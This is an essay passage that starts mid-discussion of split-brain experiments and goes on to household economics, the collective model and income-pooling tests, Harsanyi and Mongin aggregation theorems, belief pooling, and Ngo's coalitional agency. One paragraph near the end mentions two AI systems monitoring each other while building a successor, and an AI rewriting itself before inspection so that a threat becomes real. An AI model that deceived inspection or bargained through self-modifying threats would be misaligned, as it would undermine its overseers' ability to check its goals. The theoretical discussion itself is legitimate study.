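| TJ | complete | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| NR | complete | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | complete | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT did as well on the tests of vision, language and pattern-building. TJ, by contrast, could not even arrange four coloured cubes in a square when asked to copy a pattern with her right hand, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then built most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. Brain scans fit this difference. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two halves remained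 coordinated in patients with partial cuts, and that only complete cuts disrupted this coordination widely.

The numbers are small, and Bekir and colleagues counted a result as a failure whenever it was not significantly better than chance. NR named three of five objects held in his left hand, which counted as a failure, but four would have counted as a success. He also built the cube patterns equally well with either hand. TJ's 4 out of 30 is much stronger evidence, since random guessing would give seven or eight.

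BT's case suggests that the number of subagents does not rise in proportion to the number of severed connections. Cutting nearly all the fibres had no visible effect on him, and cutting the last centimetre might have made him like TJ. Time since surgery may also matter. BT took his tests about six years after his operation, whereas some earlier patients with a similar remnant had partial losses when researchers tested them within months. Miller's team suspects that BT's brain rerouted signals through the surviving fibres.

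All these tests concern what each half of the brain knows, and they reveal much less about whether the halves want different things, which a full claim of two agents would also require. To find out, De Haan and colleagues proposed having a patient choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity. A scanner could read the signal from each half separately. Two independent choosers with no favourites would agree about a quarter of the time. Frequent disagreement would be strong evidence for two agents, but agreement would be harder to interpret, because the halves shared one life until the operation and might well have the same favourites.

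## A married couple: who receives the money and how it is spent

A married couple is two agents, but for much of the twentieth century economists modelled the household as one buyer with one utility function. This was convenient because most spending surveys list what a household bought but not whom it was for. Paul Samuelson suggested in 1956 that family members might agree on common goals, and Gary Becker argued from 1974 that one generous member could make the whole family act like a single agent.

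The unitary model of the household treats a couple as a single buyer. It predicts income pooling, which means that what the couple buys depends on their total income and not on which spouse receives it. Moving €100 a month from the husband's pay to the wife's account changes neither the budget nor the buyer's tastes, so the couple should buy the same things. A government that pays a benefit to mothers in the hope of helping children would then help them no more than if it paid fathers. By this measure, a couple's choices are coherent if they depend on total income and prices but not on whose income it is.

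Failing the test is more informative than passing it, which would not prove that a couple is one agent. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, note that spouses who do not cooperate at all can sometimes pass. Suppose each decides separately how much to put towards the heating. If €10 of income moves from the husband to the wife, he may pay €10 less and she €10 more, which leaves the house just as warm and each spouse with as much as before for everything else.

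### Becker's generous head

Becker's argument for income pooling, the rotten kid theorem, is that if a caring head of the family gives money to all the other members, even the most selfish of them does best by maximising the family's total income (Bergstrom, 2005, *The Rotten Kid Theorem*).

Suppose a husband earns €80, his selfish wife earns €20, and he wants them both to have the same amount to spend. He gives her €30, so each spends €50. She could earn €10 more by taking the car on days when he needs it for work, but this would cost him €15. The family's total would fall to €95, he would reduce his gift until each of them had €47.50, and she would be worse off. So she leaves him the car, even though she cares only about herself. If the government now moves a €10 benefit from him to her, he cuts his gift from €30 to €20, and they each still spend €50.

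This works only while the husband is giving his wife money. If she earned €70 and he earned €30, he would want €20 from her but could not take it, so a benefit paid to her would stay with her. He must also be able to adjust his gift after she has acted.

*A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 1989) showed by examples that the theorem also requires transferable utility. Roughly, this means that money must shift well-being between family members at a rate that does not depend on what they have done. Saving breaks this condition. A selfish son who expects his mother's help next year has a reason to spend too much this year, because she will give him more if he is poorer. The family as a whole then ends up with a worse plan than it could have had.

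### Two buyers and a moving weight

Pierre-André Chiappori proposed an alternative, the collective model, in 1988. Each spouse has a separate utility function, and the model leaves open how they argue, bargain or take turns. It assumes only that the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other use of the money would make one spouse better off without making the other worse off. Under standard assumptions, any such outcome maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities. The weights are called Pareto weights, and they measure how much each spouse's utility counts in the joint choice. (Harsanyi's theorem, the subject of the next section, leads to a similar sum.)

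Let the couple have €100, of which the wife spends *w* and the husband *h*, and let *m* be her weight. They solve

$$\max_{w,h}\; m\ln(w)+(1-m)\ln(h)\quad\text{subject to } w+h=100$$

The logarithm means each extra euro matters less the more a person already has. At the best division, moving a euro from one spouse to the other brings no gain, so *m*/*w* = (1 − *m*)/*h*, which gives *w* = 100*m*. With *m* = 0.4, the wife spends €40 and the husband €60. If *m* rises to 0.5, each spends €50. Total income, prices and both spouses' tastes are unchanged, and both divisions are efficient. An observer who models the couple as one buyer would think the couple's tastes had changed.

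If *m* never changed, the weighted sum would be a fixed utility function and the couple would fit the unitary model. The two models therefore differ in their predictions about "distribution factors", such as divorce law, which may affect the balance of power but don't affect the budget or anyone's tastes. Chiappori, Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix (2002) studied working American couples without children and found that wives worked fewer hours, and husbands more, where divorce laws favoured women. The laws had no significant effect on the hours of single people. A couple that acted as a single buyer with fixed goals would have no obvious reason to respond to divorce law.

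In the collective model, all distribution factors must act through the same number, the weight *m*. If the weight could move to fit any purchase, the model would explain as little as the desires that Dennett attributed to his lectern. Suppose that paying a benefit to the wife raises monthly spending on children's clothes by €6 and lowers spending on tobacco by €3. If a small change in divorce law raises spending on children's clothes by €2, it must lower spending on tobacco by €1, because the ratio between the two effects has to be the same, a condition economists call proportionality. Browning and colleagues explain that this is the model's only testable implication when prices do not vary, unless one assumes more about people's tastes. In that case, a researcher with just one distribution factor can reject the unitary model but never the collective one.

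### The British child benefit reform

Couples in which the wife has more income of her own spend differently. Duncan Thomas (1990) found in Brazil that children were healthier in households where more of the unearned income came from the wife. But women who plan further ahead may save more, which gives them more unearned income, and may also spend more on their children. The same pattern could therefore appear even if each household had one fixed utility function. To test income pooling, researchers need something outside the family to change who gets the money.

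Britain made such a change in the late 1970s. Until April 1977, most state support for children came through the tax system, so it raised the take-home pay of the higher earner, usually the father. By 1979 the government had replaced it with child benefit, a tax-free payment made directly to the mother. In 1979–80 the benefit for two children was worth 7.8 per cent of a male manual worker's gross earnings, according to figures in the parliamentary record, Hansard (1981).

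Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997) compared families in the government's annual Family Expenditure Survey before and after the reform. They looked at clothing because it is one of the few things in the survey that clearly belongs to a man, a woman or a child. They divided spending on women's clothing and on children's clothing each by spending on men's, so that a general change in clothes shopping would largely cancel out. Both ratios rose significantly after the reform.

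The reform also left some families with substantially more money in total, which complicates the comparison. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, raised a more serious challenge by repeating the analysis for couples without children. The reform gave these couples nothing, yet their spending on women's clothing had also risen relative to men's, so fashion or women's growing earnings might explain the whole shift. Hotchkiss concluded that none of the several explanations examined could rule out either bargaining or income pooling.

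Jennifer Ward-Batts (2008) used records of individual households, where both earlier studies had used averages for groups of households, and found no similar shift among childless couples. Browning and colleagues find this reply convincing and add that Hotchkiss's timing was inconsistent. Ward-Batts also covered many more goods. After the reform, families with children spent a larger share of their income on toys, pocket money and meals out, and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff. The fall in tobacco spending makes it harder to explain the shift in clothing spending by a general change in family life.

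Fisher (2015) reports in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption* that Ward-Batts's estimates imply spending on women's clothing rose by about 22 per cent and spending on men's fell by about 43 per cent. The money that changed hands was about 6 per cent of household spending. Clothing made up some 12 per cent of the budget at the time, so a modest shift in the whole budget could cause a large percentage change in spending on one person's clothes.

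Fisher studied a similar British reform from 2003. Before the reform, low-income families usually received a tax credit in the man's wages. The new Child Tax Credit went to whichever parent the couple named as the main carer, which was the woman in 87 per cent of cases. For a typical two-child family, it was worth about 8 per cent of household spending. Fisher compared the spending of low-income and middle-income couples with children between 2001 and 2005, using a sample of 3,757 couples and assuming that without the reform both groups' spending would have changed by the same percentage.

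This time the estimated rises in clothing spending, 14.5 per cent for women's and 4.7 per cent for men's, were not close to statistically significant. The margins of error include Ward-Batts's 22 per cent rise for women's clothing but exclude a fall of anything like 43 per cent for men's. Fisher suggests that clothing had become less contentious because it was cheaper and now took only about 5 per cent of the budget, or that mothers were already buying most of the clothes at the supermarket.

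Other spending did change. Low-income families cut gambling by about 34 per cent relative to middle-income ones, and they spent much more on home improvements, though from a base of only £1.31 a week. The families most affected spent less on holidays. Fisher's explanation is that a man who thinks the marriage might end would rather have a holiday now than a better house that he may have to leave. This is plausible, but Fisher tested 14 kinds of spending, and one or two would probably pass the loosest of the usual significance thresholds by chance. The 2003 results support the claim that who receives the money affects how it is spent, but they do not show that it affects spending on the same goods in every period.

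### Cash transfers in Mexico

Both British studies compare groups that may differ for other reasons, but a Mexican evaluation compared villages assigned at random. PROGRESA, a government programme for poor rural families, paid cash to mothers on condition that their children attended school and the family kept up with health checks. The grant came to about 20 per cent of the average recipient's household income. Of the 506 villages, 320 started the programme in June 1998 and the other 186 in late 1999.

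*Efficient responses to targeted cash transfers* (Attanasio and Lechene, 2013) studies couples in these villages who had no other adults at home. By May 1999, total consumption was about 16 per cent higher in the villages that received the money. Families that become richer normally spend a smaller share of their budget on food, and Attanasio and Lechene confirmed this pattern among Mexican households that the programme had not yet reached. But food took 79.5 per cent of the budget in the villages with the programme and 80.0 per cent in those without, a difference too small to be significant. A unitary model based only on the fact that these families had become richer would have predicted a clear fall. Attanasio and Lechene argue that the extra income lowered the food share, while the mothers' new control over money raised it again.

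To test the collective model, the researchers needed a second distribution factor. They used each spouse's relatives in the same village, reasoning that a wife has a stronger position at home if she has more and richer relatives nearby than her husband does. They divided food into starches, pulses, fruit and vegetables, animal products and everything else. Both the programme and the relatives affected how families divided their spending among these groups, which counts against the unitary model. As far as the data could show, the ratio of the two effects was the same for every group, as the collective model requires. In a comparison much like the one involving the clerk's lunches, the collective model also predicted the effect of the extra income on purchases better than a unitary model did.

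Randomisation made the villages comparable at the start, but PROGRESA gave mothers money and also required them to attend courses, which may have changed what they wanted to feed their families. Attanasio and Lechene argue that tastes did not change, but the experiment cannot show whether they are right, because no village received the same money through fathers.

A South African study comes closer to that comparison. When the government extended old-age pensions to most of the black population, some households received one through a grandmother and others through a grandfather. Esther Duflo (2003) found that a grandmother's pension greatly improved the health of girls in the household, while a grandfather's had no significant effect. But Fisher mentions a study from Brazil (Braido and colleagues, 2012) that found evidence of income pooling. Browning and colleagues list many rejections of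 pooling and no exceptions, and they suspect that journals are reluctant to publish papers that merely confirm the conventional view.

### Efficient without fixed goals

Economists can also test whether a couple acts as one buyer by looking at how its purchases respond to prices. If a single buyer receives just enough compensation to stay equally well off, a €1 rise in the price of beer changes purchases of bread by exactly as much as a €1 rise in the price of bread changes purchases of beer. An efficient couple may break this rule, but only in a limited way, because every departure must come from the one weight. Browning and colleagues report three studies that applied both tests to single men, single women and couples. Single people's purchases were consistent with one utility function. Couples' purchases were not, but they were consistent with the collective model. This makes it less likely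 that couples fail the single-buyer test merely because nobody's shopping fits a utility function. One group of couples, traditional rural households in Turkey, did behave like a single buyer.

Treating a couple as a single buyer may cause only a small error. In *Income and Outcomes*, Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) found that spending on each partner in childless Canadian couples depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes. But according to the 2010 review, the wife's share of spending was only 2.3 percentage points higher if she earned three quarters of the couple's income instead of one quarter. Couples differ from one another much more than such figures suggest. In a Danish survey that asked for whom each item was bought, the average split was almost exactly even, yet in close to half of households one partner received about twice as much as the other. Most of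 this variation remains unexplained. Browning and colleagues acknowledge that there is no coherent theory of what determines the split, so researchers tend to try whatever variables their survey contains.

Some households also use their resources inefficiently, so they fit neither the unitary model nor the collective one. Christopher Udry (1996) found that in farming households in Burkina Faso, wives' plots yielded less than husbands' plots with the same crop in the same year, because the husbands' plots received more labour and fertiliser. Moving some of that labour and fertiliser to the wives' plots would have produced more food for the household to share. Browning and colleagues call this the most convincing evidence of inefficiency.

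A couple that does fit the collective model wastes nothing at any given moment but has no fixed set of goals. Suppose the couple from the example has €100 a week, and the wife's weight is 0.7 in the first week and 0.3 in the second. Her goods cost €2 each and his cost €1 each in the first week, and these prices are swapped in the second.

| | Wife's weight | Bought for her | Bought for him | Cost at the other week's prices |
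|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.7 | 35 | 30 | €95 |
| Week 2 | 0.3 | 30 | 35 | €95 |

In each week the couple could have bought the other week's basket and had €5 left over, so their choices violate GARP, as the fruit buyer's did with the peaches and plums. Yet each spouse's tastes stayed the same, and no other division of either week's money would have made one of them better off without making the other worse off. To forecast what this couple will buy in the third week, an observer needs both utility functions, the prices and some idea of what is changing the weight on each spouse's utility.

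## Two partners who merge their goals and beliefs

A couple with fixed Pareto weights would fit the unitary model, so two partners could deliberately try to become one rational agent. They might found a firm, appoint a trustee or buy a robot to act for both of them. Economists have known since the 1950s that if the partners agree about the facts, the merged agent's goals must take a simple form. If they disagree, there may be no single set of beliefs and goals that fairly represents both.

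### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked what a group's preferences must look like if the group is as rational as its members. For two partners, Alice and Bob, the theorem needs four assumptions:

1. Alice's and Bob's preferences over lotteries both meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. So do the merged agent's.
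3. All three agree on the probabilities in every lottery.
4. The merged agent respects agreement between the partners. If both are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent. If one partner prefers a lottery and the other has no objection, the merged agent prefers it too. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

It follows that the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of the partners' utilities, with positive weights:

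$$U = w_A U_A + w_B U_B$$

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later writers have given several correct proofs. To see why the sum is unavoidable, suppose Alice and Bob are planning a week's holiday.

| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1 | 0 |
| Mountains | 0 | 1 |
| City | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Home | 0 | 0 |

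A lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the sea, a 40 per cent chance of the mountains and a 20 per cent chance of staying at home is worth 0.4 to each partner, the same as the city. Both partners are indifferent between the lottery and the city, so the merged agent must be too. If its utility is 0 for home, *a* for the sea and *b* for the mountains, it values the lottery at 0.4*a* + 0.4*b*. It must therefore value the city at 0.4*a* + 0.4*b*, which is *a* times Alice's utility plus *b* times Bob's. A similar argument works for any other destination. Because Alice prefers the sea to home and Bob is indifferent between them, *a* must be positive.

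*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the merged agent violates the Pareto principle only slightly, its utility is still close to a weighted sum. But the theorem does not determine the weights, and since Alice's and Bob's utilities have no common unit, even "equal weights" means nothing until someone chooses a scale. One convention gives each partner the same distance between best and worst outcome. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) points out that this convention loses its appeal when the set of possible outcomes changes. If a week on the moon became possible and only Alice cared for it, her range would have to be rescaled, and her preference for the sea would count for less.

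### One cake and a coin toss

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks a weighted sum gives partners too few options. In his example, Alice's and Bob's utilities are linear in cake, so each values the last slice as much as the first. If Alice's weight is 0.6, giving her the whole cake scores 0.6 and an even split scores 0.5, so she gets all of it. If her weight is 0.4, Bob gets all of it. If the weights are equal, every division scores 0.5, and the merged agent is indifferent. A tiny side benefit could then lead it to give the whole cake to one of them. The couple who divided €100 avoided this problem only because each extra euro mattered less to them the more they had.

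Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cake. The merged agent can't share that preference, because the expected utility of a gamble is an average of its prizes' utilities and so can't exceed the utility of the best prize. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. If the cake can't be cut and the merged agent cares equally about both partners, it is indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the cake to Alice. Diamond thought that a society should prefer the toss because it gives Bob a chance. He accepted the independence condition for individuals but not for societies.

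The mathematician Scott Garrabrant goes further and rejects independence for rational agents in general. He thinks they should be able to lock in a value such as fairness because of an agreement they made earlier, or even one they would have made. One way to build in fairness is to multiply the partners' expected utilities instead of adding them. Giving Alice the cake then scores 1 × 0 = 0, and the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

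This rule runs into trouble once the coin has landed. If Alice wins and the agent applies the rule again, a new toss still scores 0.25 and honouring the old one scores 0. The agent would pay a little for another toss, then for another, which is a money pump. It can escape by remembering that Bob has already had his chance. But then "Alice gets the cake after a fair toss" and "Alice gets the cake without one" are different outcomes, and an agent that values them differently need not violate independence. The philosopher John Broome defended the axiom along these lines. The problem is the same as with tea, coffee and juice, because if an observer may always split outcomes more finely, the axiom rules nothing out. Even with this defence, the merged agent can value the toss only if Alice or Bob does. If both care only about cake, they are indifferent between the two versions of Alice's win, so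 by the Pareto principle the merged agent must be indifferent as well.

Ngo's critics reply that the partners should toss the coin before they merge. The partners should want their merged agent to be efficient, as couples are in the collective model. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes the geometry. Plot each policy the merged agent might follow as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Since the partners can toss a coin between any two policies, they can also reach every point on the line between them, so the region of possible points has no dents. The efficient policies lie on its outer edge, and at any point there one can lay a ruler against the edge without cutting into the region. The slope of the ruler gives a pair of weights, and the policy at that point maximises the weighted sum of the two utilities. Where the edge is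 curved, only one policy does so. Where it is straight, as with the cake, several do, and Alice and Bob can toss a coin to decide which agent to build, then build an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

Partners with linear utilities may also benefit from an agent that looks unfair on any given day. Suppose Alice and Bob like different cakes. On half of all days their ingredients would make three cakes for Alice or two for Bob, and on the other days two for Alice or three for Bob. If they always split the ingredients evenly, each gets 1.25 cakes a day on average. An agent that weights their utilities equally bakes only for whoever would get more cakes that day, so each gets 1.5 on average.

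Ngo accepts the arithmetic but doubts that real partners could sustain such a deal. Each partner has a reason to misstate what their cakes cost. A partner who learns that no more cake is coming has a reason to leave the deal. And a friend of Alice's could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's money to her. These are good reasons to expect few perfect mergers, but they do not count against the theorem, which describes the goals a merged agent would have if the partners built one.

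### When the partners disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's third assumption is the most likely to fail in practice, because people who want the same things often disagree about how to get them. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each puts his own chance of winning at 85 per cent, his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so he prefers to fight. But the two utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. An agent that weighs the men equally must therefore forbid the duel, whatever it believes about who will win, even though both men want to fight.

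Changing the weights would not solve the problem in general. Suppose Alice and Bob run a business, and Alice puts the chance of a boom next year at 80 per cent while Bob puts it at 20 per cent. If a prize matters only to Alice, she would rather receive it in a boom than in a slump, because she thinks a boom is more likely, and Bob doesn't care. By the Pareto principle, the merged agent must share her preference, so it must think a boom is more likely than a slump. If a prize matters only to Bob, the same reasoning requires the merged agent to think a slump is more likely. No single probability satisfies both conditions, so the merged agent can avoid the contradiction only by ignoring one of the partners.

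The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved a general version in 1995, following work by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser. Mongin used Leonard Savage's extension of expected utility theory, in which one can infer both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. If the members of a group differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities, and the group obeys Savage's axioms, then the strong Pareto principle (the one stated above) leads to a contradiction. A weaker version, which applies only when every member strictly prefers the same option, leads to a form of dictatorship in which the group's probabilities or its utilities must be those of one member.

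Requiring less of the agents helps surprisingly little. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) studies agents who consider many probabilities possible, some more plausible than others, and who may leave options unranked. A planner who respects their unanimous preferences must still ignore somebody unless there is a probability that all of them find most plausible. For example, the planner has to ignore either Alice or Bob if the single probability of a boom that Alice finds most plausible is 61 per cent, Bob's is 60, and each cares about something the other doesn't.

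In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that the Pareto principle is at fault. He calls an agreement spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group welcomes the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to sweep away a way of life it considers backward. The other treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. At least one group is wrong about what the bridge will do, and Mongin denies that their agreement gives an outsider any reason to build it. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar case, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all vote for a two-thirds rule because each side believes it has more than two thirds of the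 voters.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore limit the principle to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. This restores a result like Harsanyi's. The group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs, though the two sets of weights can differ. Alice and Bob's business could then put the chance of a boom at 50 per cent, and the group would reject the two gentlemen's duel.

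### Averaging beliefs can lose information

Averaging probabilities in this way is called linear pooling, and Mongin has a counterexample to it. Suppose one in ten balls in an urn is white and the rest are black. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both balls are white. An observer who has seen neither draw asks them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls, meaning none or two. Alice knows that hers was white, so the number is even only if Bob's was white too, and she answers 10 per cent. Bob reasons the same way and gives the same answer. The average is 10 per cent, but an observer who understands the set-up can work out that the number is certainly even, because anyone with a black ball would have answered 90 per cent, so both must have drawn white.

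Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. If β is each member's share of influence, and Z is whatever number makes the results add up to 1, the two rules are

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o)=\sum_i \beta_i P_i(o) \qquad\qquad P_{\log}(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

With equal shares, they give very different answers about the urn.

| | Both white | Only Alice's white | Only Bob's white | Neither |
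|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's belief | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's belief | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Linear pool | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the partners' beliefs are merged by multiplication, anything that one partner can rule out stays ruled out. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* notes that logarithmic pooling avoids this kind of problem. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that even the limited Pareto principle can force a group to override what all its members would prefer if they shared their private information. But multiplication doesn't work in every case. If Alice and Bob start at 50 per cent and then each find independent evidence that justifies 80 per cent, both rules give 80 per cent, although the combined evidence justifies 94 per cent. The simplest remedy is for the partners to talk. Once Alice and Bob hear each other's answers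 about the urn, each can make the same inference as the observer.

### Letting the weights settle a bet

Partners can benefit from a disagreement if they know that talking won't resolve it. Critch and Russell imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

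No robot with fixed weights can carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is below a third, it gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour, and if her weight is above two thirds, it gives everything to her. In between, it cuts the cake in half. (At exactly a third or two thirds it is indifferent between two of these, but even then one partner expects no more than 20.)

Critch and Russell proved that an efficient agent must judge each partner's interests by that partner's own beliefs. It must also multiply each partner's weight by the probability, under that partner's beliefs, of what has happened since the merger. The following example applies this to the business, with partners who begin with equal weights.

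| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to a boom | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight × probability | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight after a boom | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight after a slump | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are rescaled to add up to 1. If the business has €100 to pay out and the partners have the logarithmic utilities of the earlier couple, Alice gets €80 after a boom and €20 after a slump, and Bob gets the reverse. Each of them values this arrangement as much as a certain €61, whereas an even split would give each only €50. If they disagree just as strongly about the second year and it also brings a boom, Alice's weight rises to 0.94.

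The efficient merged agent therefore has no fixed utility function over the things that Alice and Bob care about. When it sees a boom, it shifts its goals towards Alice's, whereas an ordinary rational agent would change only its beliefs. Harsanyi's fixed sum is the special case in which Alice and Bob give every event the same probability, so the weights don't change.

In theory, the merged partners can still be modelled as a single agent. Suppose a hidden coin flip has decided whether Alice or Bob is right about both how the world works and which goals to pursue. An agent that doesn't know how the coin landed, and updates on what it sees, behaves exactly like the efficient merged agent. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls the coin a fiction, and it does treat a question of fact and a question of value as one. He speculates that a person who implicitly combined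 several outlooks in this way might experience a shift between them as finding the answer to a moral question.

Critch's agent fully satisfies the Pareto principle, so it would also let the duel go ahead. Mongin would call that a mistake, but Mongin is asking which agreements an outsider ought to endorse. Critch's question, which agreements the partners would sign, matters more for predicting what a joint venture will do. Agreements that resemble the duel are fairly common, such as contracts that pay one side if prices rise and the other if they fall.

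Critch lists several things the theorem leaves out. Serving only Alice is also efficient, so the partners still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each has an alternative to fall back on if talks fail. They may gain by misreporting their beliefs or goals. The theorem also assumes that each partner knows what the other believes but doesn't change their own beliefs in response. If Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, she should treat his opinion as evidence, and might give up some weight in exchange for what he knows. After a few booms, Bob also has little left to gain from the arrangement and a strong reason to leave it.

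### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use pooling to combine goals as well as beliefs. They describe an agent by a single probability distribution over outcomes, in which the outcomes it favours have high probability. The idea comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which an agent predicts what it wants to happen and then acts to make the prediction come true. Lee and colleagues set an agent's welfare from an outcome equal to the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. An agent *i* gains by joining a group with the pooled distribution *P* if

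$$\sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o) \;>\; \sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o)$$

The left side is its expected welfare when outcomes follow the group's distribution, and the right side is its expected welfare when they follow its own distribution.

With only two outcomes, the members of a group can never all gain. Suppose one agent gives the first outcome 80 per cent and another gives it 60 per cent. Both do better as that outcome becomes more likely, so the 80 per cent agent gains only if the group gives it more than 80 per cent. Any pool of the two lies between 60 and 80 per cent, so that agent cannot gain. If the second agent instead gives the first outcome 20 per cent, the pool lies between 20 and 80 per cent and both agents lose.

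Suppose there is a third outcome, a compromise. Alice gives it 90 per cent, her own plan 9 per cent and Bob's plan 1 per cent. Bob also gives the compromise 90 per cent, but he gives 9 per cent to his own plan and 1 per cent to Alice's.

| | Alice's plan | Compromise | Bob's plan | Alice's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 9% | 90% | 1% | −0.36 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 93.8% | 3.1% | −0.32 |
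| Linear pool | 5% | 90% | 5% | −0.45 |

Multiplying the partners' probabilities favours the outcome that both find likely, and both gain. The linear pool makes both worse off, and Lee and colleagues prove that it can never benefit some members without harming others, however many outcomes there are. Linear pooling amounts to picking one member at random to decide, so each is sometimes subject to another's preferences.

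Even with logarithmic pooling, some sets of agents can't all gain, whatever the weights. When an agent does gain by joining a group, its own subagents may still lose. For example, a person might be glad overall to join a hard-working team but get less of the sleep that one of their subagents wants.

These theorems depend on treating log-probability as welfare. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that developers train language models to give high log-probability to real text. But training a model to increase a quantity doesn't make that quantity good for the model, and a forecaster who gives an earthquake a 90 per cent chance need not want one. The objection is weaker for a system that produces the outcomes it predicts, as a language model does when it writes. Even then, it is odd to compare the pool with Alice acting alone. With these utilities, she would do best by getting the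 compromise every time, which would give her −0.11. A rational agent acting alone would always choose it, and no merger could make that agent better off. On her own, Alice picks something she likes less one time in ten. She gains from the pool because it does so less often, not because Bob gives up anything she wanted.

The impossibility result for two outcomes depends on the same step. If Alice's distribution favoured one outcome although she would be happier with the other, and Bob were in the opposite position, any pool of their distributions would benefit both. Splitting a system into subagents also doesn't show that those subagents exist. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent can be factored into any number of distinct subagents, but they say that these need not match anything identifiable inside a trained model. A decomposition chosen after the fact is no better supported than the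 beliefs Dennett invented for his lectern.

### Markets, auctions and votes inside an agent

Ngo's broader proposal, coalitional agency, is that an agent consists of subagents that keep competing and cooperating after they have joined. Each subagent is a roughly internally consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. The subagents agree on a procedure that gives them little reason to lie about what they want, whereas adding up their utilities would encourage each to lie. The model for this procedure is "I cut, you choose", where a cutter who doesn't know the other person's tastes does best to cut the cake evenly.

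Ngo suggests that subagents make decisions by using a market for predictions and an auction for plans. In the market, they trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the whole agent's belief about that event. Subagents that forecast well grow richer and move prices more, much as Alice's weight grows after a boom. A market is less suitable for plans because someone has to coordinate all the steps, so subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. A sensible subagent won't bid more than it expects to earn, although it might overbid now to mislead its rivals later.

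The subagents vote on goals, which no future event can prove right or wrong. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose Alice and Bob are subagents with half the votes each, and each has a plan worth 1 to itself and 0 to the other. If both vote for their own plans, each expects 0.5. A compromise worth 0.7 to each would be better, so they have a reason to agree to vote for it. But if Bob keeps to the agreement, Alice can vote for her own plan and expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so something outside the vote has to enforce the agreement. Another weakness, which Ngo himself notes, is that subagents gain by starting from extreme positions and demanding concessions.

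Critics object that such an agent wastes opportunities. If Alice controls some decisions and Bob others, their actions may clash, and a single agent maximising a weighted sum of their utilities could do better for both. Ngo answers that neither would trust the other to run that agent, just as countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition because they don't trust anyone with unchecked power. One proposed solution is for two AI systems to build a successor together, monitoring each other as they do, and then give it everything they own. Ngo thinks this works only if the systems' goals are written explicitly in their code, which is not true of neural networks. Even then, a system could threaten to be furious if it gets no cake, and rewrite itself before inspection to make the threat true.

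Ngo also hopes that one theory will cover minds, companies and countries. (Jan Kulveit's work on hierarchical agency, also discussed in connection with teams of AI agents, has a similar aim.) One good reason to doubt this is that the parts of an animal live or die together, so evolution has given them strong reasons to cooperate, while the members of a company can leave and prosper elsewhere. Ngo's central hypothesis is that rational agents who bargain over procedures would often end up with something like these markets, auctions and votes. Ngo has not proved this, and calls the work vague and tentative.

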